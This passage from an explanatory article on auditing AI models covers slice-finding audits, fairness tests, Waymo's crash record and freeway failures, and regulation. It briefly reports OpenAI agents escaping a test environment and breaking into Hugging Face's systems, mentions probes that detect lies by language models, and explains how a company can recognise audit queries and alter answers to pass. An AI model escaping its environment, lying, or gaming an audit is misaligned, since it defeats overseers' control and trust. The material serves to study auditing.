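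Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 448 graduate-level science questions. Instead of running a real model, they assigned each question a probability of being answered correctly, which let them plant failures. In the worst case, accuracy was between 25% and 40% on chemistry and at least 85% on biology and physics. The threshold was 85%, the minimum prevalence was 5%, and each audit could use up to 250 questions. After every answer, the automated auditor retrained a small predictor of the model's accuracy and bet on the questions with the lowest predicted accuracy.

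The version with both improvements detected the planted failures most often. An auditor who already knew the failing slice needed only about 15 to 25 questions. Auditors who followed a fixed plan, such as sampling evenly across subjects, often passed models that had a failing slice. No method reported a failure when there was none, but accuracy on chemistry in that test was at least 92%, well above the threshold.

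The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes with a language model. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58%, on whether a patient was high priority, to 100%, on the date of last substance use. If the system were equally good at every category, chance would lower agreement in the worst category to only about 80%, so most of the gap between 58% and 88% is probably real.

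With the threshold at 83%, 11 categories fell short. The auditor was not given the accuracy of any category, but it learned to sample the weak ones more often, and the correlation between how often it sampled a category and the system's accuracy there was −0.84. The version with both improvements again detected the failure most often and with the fewest notes, except for an auditor that was given the weak categories in advance.

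### Averaging cases chosen for difficulty

The error rate in such an audit is not the model's average error rate. Suppose an auditor suspects that a fracture model does poorly on portable X-rays, and so tests it on 100 of them and 100 others. The model gets about 60 of the portable X-rays and 3 of the others wrong, a combined error rate of about 32%, while its true average is 6%. The auditor can recover the true average by weighting the error rate for each kind of X-ray by how common that kind is.

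When the auditor picks individual cases, the weights depend on how likely each case was to be picked. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use a cheap model to predict where the tested model will do badly and pick those cases more often. They then multiply the loss on the m-th case by

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × qₘ) − 1)

Here N is the number of available cases, M is the number the auditor can label, and qₘ is the probability that the auditor would pick this case. If the auditor picks purely at random, every weight is 1. If the first of 200 picks from 10,000 cases was five times as likely as a random pick, its weight is about 0.22. On text classification tasks, this method typically estimated the average loss 25% to 50% more accurately than random testing with the same number of labels.

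A few large weights can dominate the estimate, as in importance sampling, if the model used to predict which cases are hard is wrong. A case with a hundredth of the normal chance of selection gets a weight of about 98. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that this weighting did no better than random testing when models wrote out their answers. In their own method, a smaller model answers each question ten times, and the questions are sorted into five groups by how much its answers vary. They label more questions in the groups with more varied answers, pick at random within each group, and weight the groups by size. A poor grouping makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it. On average, the method needed 23% fewer labels than random testing for the same precision.

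No formula can correct an average if the auditor chose cases by intuition, because the selection probabilities are then unknown. The same is true if some kinds of case had no chance of selection.

### Measuring one gap with few queries

Other adaptive audits measure how differently a model treats two groups named in advance, rather than searching for the worst slice, and try to use as few queries as possible. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann et al., 2026) estimates the difference in a model's AUC between two groups. Its method, BAFA, trains small stand-in models to reproduce the audited model's answers so far. It looks for the stand-ins with the largest and smallest gaps between the groups, and takes the true gap to lie between those two values. It then queries the audited model on the cases where these two stand-ins disagree most, which rules out some possibilities, and repeats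 until the range is narrow enough.

On a hate speech detector with a planted gap of about 0.14, BAFA needed 144 queries on average to get within 0.02 of the true gap, while random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. On GPT-4.1-mini, which predicted occupations from short biographies, BAFA needed 340 and random sampling 1,748. But the real gaps there were only 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap. BAFA was also less accurate than random sampling for roughly the first 100 queries. Its range contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for the hate speech detector, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which the small stand-ins resemble less closely. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the range as a guarantee in such cases. BAFA reduces the number of queries but not the number of labels, because the auditor must already know the correct answer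 and the group for every case.

A regulator may only need to know whether a gap exceeds a legal limit. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tests cases in random order and, after each one, compares how well the data fit a gap above the limit and a gap within it. The audit stops when one fits much better, or after at most 4,000 cases. The table gives results for models that predict whether a person has a high income, with a limit of 5 points on the gap between men and women and 20 runs each.

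| Dataset and rate compared | True gap | Average cases tested | Right conclusion | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, positive predictions | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% | 0% |
| ACS, positive predictions | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% | 25% |
| Adult, recall | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% | 80% |
| ACS, recall | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% | 30% |

As the gap gets closer to the limit, the audit needs more cases and more often ends without an answer. Using all the available cases, up to 4,000, gave the right answer in at least 95% of runs. Pitsiorlas and colleagues borrow their stopping thresholds from a simpler problem and do not claim an exact bound on the error rate. For another ACS model, whose recall gap was under 1 point, the audit wrongly found a violation in two of the 20 runs.

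Betting can supply the missing guarantee. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, draw one person from each group at a time and multiply the stake by

1 + λ × (model's output for the first person − model's output for the second)

If λ is 0.5 and the model approves the first person and rejects the second, the stake grows by half. If the model rejects the first and approves the second, the stake halves. When both groups have the same approval rate, the bet is fair, so the auditor can stop at any time, as in the audit of the fracture model. Chugg and colleagues set λ from earlier results and extend the method to allow gaps within a tolerance.

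| Audit | Question it answers | How it selects cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repantis and colleagues | Which listed properties go with higher or lower error rates? | existing test cases, split in half |
| Zhou and colleagues | Can this auditor find slices below the threshold? | at random within slices that the auditor picks |
| Berrada and colleagues | What is the average loss? | likely failures more often, with known probabilities |
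| Hartmann and colleagues | How large is the gap between two named groups? | where the stand-in models disagree most |
| Pitsiorlas and colleagues | Is that gap above the limit? | in random order |

An auditor usually needs new cases to answer a second question. In the betting example, the model got five of six portable X-rays wrong, or 83%, although its true error rate on them is 60%. The auditor stopped because errors had just pushed the stake past 20, so the 83% is too high for much the same reason as the worst slice's 22%. The bets are sound evidence that the supplier's claim is false, but to measure the model's error rate on portable X-rays, the auditor should draw a fresh sample whose size does not depend on the results.

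## What deployed systems and published audits show

A company can calculate its model's average performance over millions of real uses. Regulators and the public notice particular failures, usually without knowing how common they are. Waymo's driverless taxis in American cities perform very well on average, but in November 2026 California restricted them because of one kind of failure.

### Waymo's average

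By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (55 fewer). The estimate for human drivers comes from police records in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the roughly 32% that are not reported, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

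The company also splits the average by type of crash. The table shows the main types of injury crash.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
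| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In many of them, another driver probably hit the Waymo from behind. According to Smart Cities Dive, from 2021 to 2024 Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports the overall result. IIHS examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had a 68% lower rate of such crashes than human drivers and an 81% lower rate of injury crashes. The two analyses differ more in their results for individual cities.

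| City | Injury crashes, Waymo's analysis | Police-reportable crashes, IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | −84% | +4% |

Waymo's worst city is Los Angeles in one analysis and Austin in the IIHS analysis. The two analyses count different crashes over different periods, so the difference doesn't show that Waymo improved in Austin. The IIHS sample in Austin was also small, and the worst of several uncertain results is likely to look worse than it is.

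### The freeway failures

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The company then paused freeway driving across the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto 2026) lists five areas where freeway driving had been allowed, including Phoenix and Miami.

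The Washington Times (2026) lists earlier failures of this kind: one entry into a construction zone in the Phoenix area on 11 April, five on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo restricted its freeway driving and recalled 3,871 cars for a software fix. According to the company's description of the defect in the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars could drive at speed into a freeway construction zone because they failed to recognise it, or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

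Waymo's average could not have revealed this problem. The human figures exclude freeways, and Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. Freeways therefore have no weight in the comparison, so even the loose m/a limit does not apply to them. The average also counts only crashes, so driving between closure cones without hitting anything does not affect it, even if construction workers are frightened.

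### What the average and the failures each justify

Waymo's average crash rate is a strong reason to let it continue on city streets. At the rates in its analysis, replacing 10 million of its miles with human driving would cause about 31 more injury crashes. Banning the cars from all roads because of the freeway failures would probably cause more injuries than it prevented.

The construction-zone failures are a strong reason to restrict the cars on freeways, because people work on foot in these zones and a car at freeway speed could kill them. The lack of collisions so far is only slightly reassuring. Even if the 16 entries reported in April, May and November had been independent, the absence of collisions would be compatible with a collision in up to 17% of entries. They were not independent, because several cars entered on the same day, sometimes at the same closure.

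California banned the cars from a larger region than the one where they were known to fail. A ban on construction zones alone would have been hard to enforce, since the cars did not always recognise the zones, which was one cause of the defect. An operator that cannot reliably recognise the failing slice has to restrict a larger region that contains it. Hospitals, by contrast, can send every portable X-ray to a radiologist because they know which machine took it.

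In July, before the ban, Governors Highway Safety Association head Jonathan Adkins said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that driverless cars should be judged by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video" or an isolated incident. That would be a good argument against acting on the clip of a car trying to pass the highway patrol if the clip were the only evidence. But the department based the ban partly on construction-zone failures that continued after a recall and earlier restrictions. Those failures are evidence that the fix did not work well enough, and a low crash rate on city streets does not outweigh them.

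The ban may still do more harm than good. Some passengers will take human-driven cars on the freeway instead, and no published comparison establishes which kind of car is safer there. Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech, says in Autonomous Vehicle International that a meaningful safety assessment "must be context-specific", taking account of the region, the type of road and the time of day. Such an assessment for freeways would require more driving data, which the ban makes harder to collect.

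The restriction will remain until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. A count of the freeway closures that its cars had encountered and correctly avoided would be much better evidence than more miles on city streets, which would not show that the problem was fixed. If the cars had avoided 3,000 independent closures without entering one, the rate of entry would probably be below one in 1,000.

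### What incident reports cannot show

Incident reports can establish that a failure happens and describe the conditions, as two other recalls of Waymo's software show. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but sometimes moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. Both descriptions are precise enough for a tester to reproduce the conditions. But calculating a failure rate would also require the number of buses and floods that the cars handled correctly.

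The same problem affects comparisons between companies. US rules require operators of self-driving cars to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS identified 89 police-reportable crashes involving Waymo's cars, 50 involving Cruise's and 10 involving Zoox's. Zoox's crash rate would be about two and a half times the human rate if its cars had driven a million miles, but a quarter of the human rate if they had driven 10 million.

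Different reporting thresholds make crash counts even harder to compare. Until 2025, a driverless car's crash had to be reported even if the car had only scraped its underside while turning into a car park, whereas people report only about half of their crashes. After removing duplicates and irrelevant reports, IIHS had 736 crashes on public roads in which the automation was driving. It judged that only 22% were serious enough for a person to have reported them to the police. Comparing the raw count with police records would therefore have made the cars look several times more dangerous than they were.

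Incident reports also depend on someone noticing the failure. Motorists can film a driverless taxi in a construction zone, but patients usually have no way of knowing that an algorithm has ranked them too low for extra care.

### Good overall scores that hid harm to a group

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, and was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they had worse access to care. At the cutoff score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that selecting patients by health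 would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

To find this problem, an auditor had to notice that cost was the wrong thing to predict and obtain a separate measure of health. Splitting the results by race would not have been enough, because comparing predicted with actual costs would have shown no problem in either group.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested chest X-ray models that learn from X-rays and the accompanying reports. These models can match specialists' average performance, but results broken down by group showed that, compared with board-certified radiologists, they more often missed disease in groups that already tend to receive worse care. The miss rates were even higher for some combinations of groups, such as Black women. The tests used existing collections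 of X-rays, so they show a risk to patients rather than harm that had already happened.

A welfare model in Amsterdam shows that a model can pass a test for differences between groups and then fail in use. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review and its partners reported on Smart Check, which the city had built to flag welfare applications for further investigation. An early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, which largely removed the difference in tests. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it kept checking results by group and found that the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. The city then abandoned the model.

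### What evaluations publish

Most published evaluations would not reveal such problems. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reviewed papers from leading computer vision and language processing conferences and found that they relied on a handful of evaluation methods. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) compared 66 papers on text-generation systems with a list of recommended practices and concluded that some areas needed drastic change.

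Reports on medical devices have similar gaps. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of 903 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed onto the market. Only 505 reported a clinical performance study. Of those, 145 (29%) gave data by sex and 117 (23%) addressed age groups. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more data than they published, but a hospital with only the public summary usually can't tell whether a device works less well for older women.

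Some recent reports include a worst-case score. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) grades language models' answers in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by doctors. It gives each model's mean score and a "worst-at-k" score, which is the expected lowest score among k answers to the same question, averaged over all questions. Like robust accuracy, this score is an average of worst cases. Even the best models' scores dropped considerably as k rose to 16.

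Suppose a model's answers score 90% nine times out of ten and 10% the other time. Its mean score is 82%, but it has only a 19% chance of avoiding a bad answer in 16 attempts. Its worst-at-16 score, the expected lowest score in 16 attempts, is therefore about 25%. The mean is more useful to a person who asks once, while a health service that will answer the same question many times learns more from the worst-at-16 score if it wants to know how bad its worst answer will be. The worst-at-16 score does not show which kinds of patient get the bad answers.

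### What the rules ask for

Rules on AI systems more often require results for groups named in advance than a search for failures that nobody has named.

| Rule | What it asks for | Search for unnamed failures? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | yearly independent audit of hiring tools, with selection rates by group | no | enforced since July 2023 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | suitable accuracy and robustness; accuracy for specific groups when appropriate | partly, through risk management | first due to apply from August 2026; Commission proposed a delay |
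| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | model evaluation, including adversarial testing | yes, for systemic risks | applies since August 2025 |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | performance overall and in relevant subgroups | no | draft issued in January 2025; not binding |

New York's law covers tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's **impact ratio** is 0.75. This ratio measures a fairness gap without using correct labels, so it cannot show whether the tool selects good employees. Auditors must report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, which would expose the fairness gerrymandering that Kearns and colleagues describe. But they may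 leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, and the law sets no minimum ratio.

Many employers may publish no audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Some of the others may not have used a tool that the law covers, but outsiders cannot tell. In December 2025 the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

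Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues note in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) that providers who breach their obligations may be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

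The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to identify "known" and "reasonably foreseeable" risks. A failing slice is arguably foreseeable if an ordinary search of the test results would reveal it, but the Act does not specify slice discovery or any other method. The duty to carry out adversarial testing comes closer to requiring a search, but it applies only to the most capable general-purpose models and is meant to find large-scale dangers, not lower accuracy for a small group of users.

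In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to analyse performance by patient characteristics such as sex, age and race, and by factors such as the site or equipment that produced the data. A manufacturer that did this would probably find the fracture model's failure on portable X-rays. It would be less likely to find a failure that depends on something nobody recorded, like the chest drains in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' X-rays.

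Owotogbe and colleagues tried to turn such broad duties into requirements for a robustness audit. They derived 43 requirements from 74 publications, and 128 practitioners rated each one. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, and the practitioners' comments led to a 44th, on components that outside suppliers control. Owotogbe and colleagues also want every robustness claim to specify the system, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions and the standard for passing, because robustness to one kind of change is not evidence of robustness to another. Nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow these requirements find more failures.

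### How much access, data and computing an auditor needs

The quality of an audit depends on what the auditor is allowed to see, even when a law requires the audit. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the investigation was limited to seven questions agreed in advance. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

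Goyal and colleagues measured how much different resources help in an audit. They trained a **probe**, a small neural network that does the auditor's job, and varied its number of queries, its size, and its access to the audited model. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answers. Higher levels added the model's raw scores or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output.

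| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | more queries and computing |
| Detect whether a developer has swapped the model's real answer for its answer to another input | 1,500 small classifiers | access, especially to early hidden layers |
| Detect lies | 4 large language models | access to one hidden layer; more data and computing helped modestly |

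Seeing inside a model helped less with the first task, which makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's predictions alone. An auditor who can query the model enough times can estimate the gap without looking at how the model works. For lies, the answer itself may contain no clue. Additional hidden layers did not always help the probe detect kinds of lie absent from its training data, but a larger probe continued to help.

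Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could use such results to negotiate. Suppose an auditor who sees only answers needs 80 queries to reach the precision that an auditor who sees raw scores reaches with 40. A company that wants to keep the scores secret could offer 40 more queries instead. The actual number of extra queries would have to come from experiments on similar models. The classifiers in the fairness task had only five input features, and the researchers could train the probe on more than a thousand models whose gaps they already knew. An auditor of a real hiring tool could not train a probe this way.

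None of the three tasks involved searching for failures that had not been specified in advance. Several worst-case methods, such as projected gradient descent and importance sampling, need more than a model's answers. Access matters little for measuring a gap between two named groups, but a regulator should not conclude from this finding that answers alone are enough for worst-case audits.

### Companies that adjust their answers

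An auditor who sees only answers also has to trust that ordinary users get the same ones. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study the case where a company recognises the auditor's queries and changes its answers to them, while continuing to treat everyone else unfairly. They note that regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance. They also mention a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm by Meta and independent scientists, which drew criticism because the algorithm behaved differently during the study than before it.

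Comparisons of approval rates are especially easy to manipulate because they ignore whether each decision is right. Suppose an auditor sends a lender 100 applications from men and 100 from women, and the lender's model approves 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The lender can hide the gap by changing only 20 answers, approving ten more women and ten fewer men.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the auditor also collect correct labels for the test cases and check how well the answers agree with them. If the lender's real model is right in 180 of the 200 cases, changing 20 answers will usually lower its measured accuracy. The auditor might, for example, treat accuracy below 85% as suspicious.

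| Which 20 answers the lender changes | Accuracy after the changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random ones, of which 18 were right | 82% | caught |
| The least certain ones, of which 12 were right | 88% | passes |
| Only wrong ones, because it knows the labels | 100% | passes |

The last row is possible if the model's 20 errors were ten qualified women it rejected and ten unqualified men it approved. The lender would then look fair and perfectly accurate to the auditor. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove more generally that a company can always pass if it knows which sets of answers the auditor would find believable and at least one of those sets is fair. An auditor should therefore keep the labels private and avoid public datasets.

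Private labels limit how much unfairness a company can hide, but it can still hide some, as the second row shows. With a stricter threshold, the auditor would catch more manipulation but might also accuse an honest company whose model is not very accurate. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that an honest company's answers always fall within the range the auditor accepts.

It also assumes that the company receives all the queries at once and can recognise them. Sending queries one at a time makes manipulation harder, because the company has to answer each one before it sees the next. An auditor can also try to look like an ordinary user, as Imana and colleagues did when they bought advertisements from Meta. This works for services that anyone can buy, but an outside auditor can't as easily pose as a hospital and submit X-rays.
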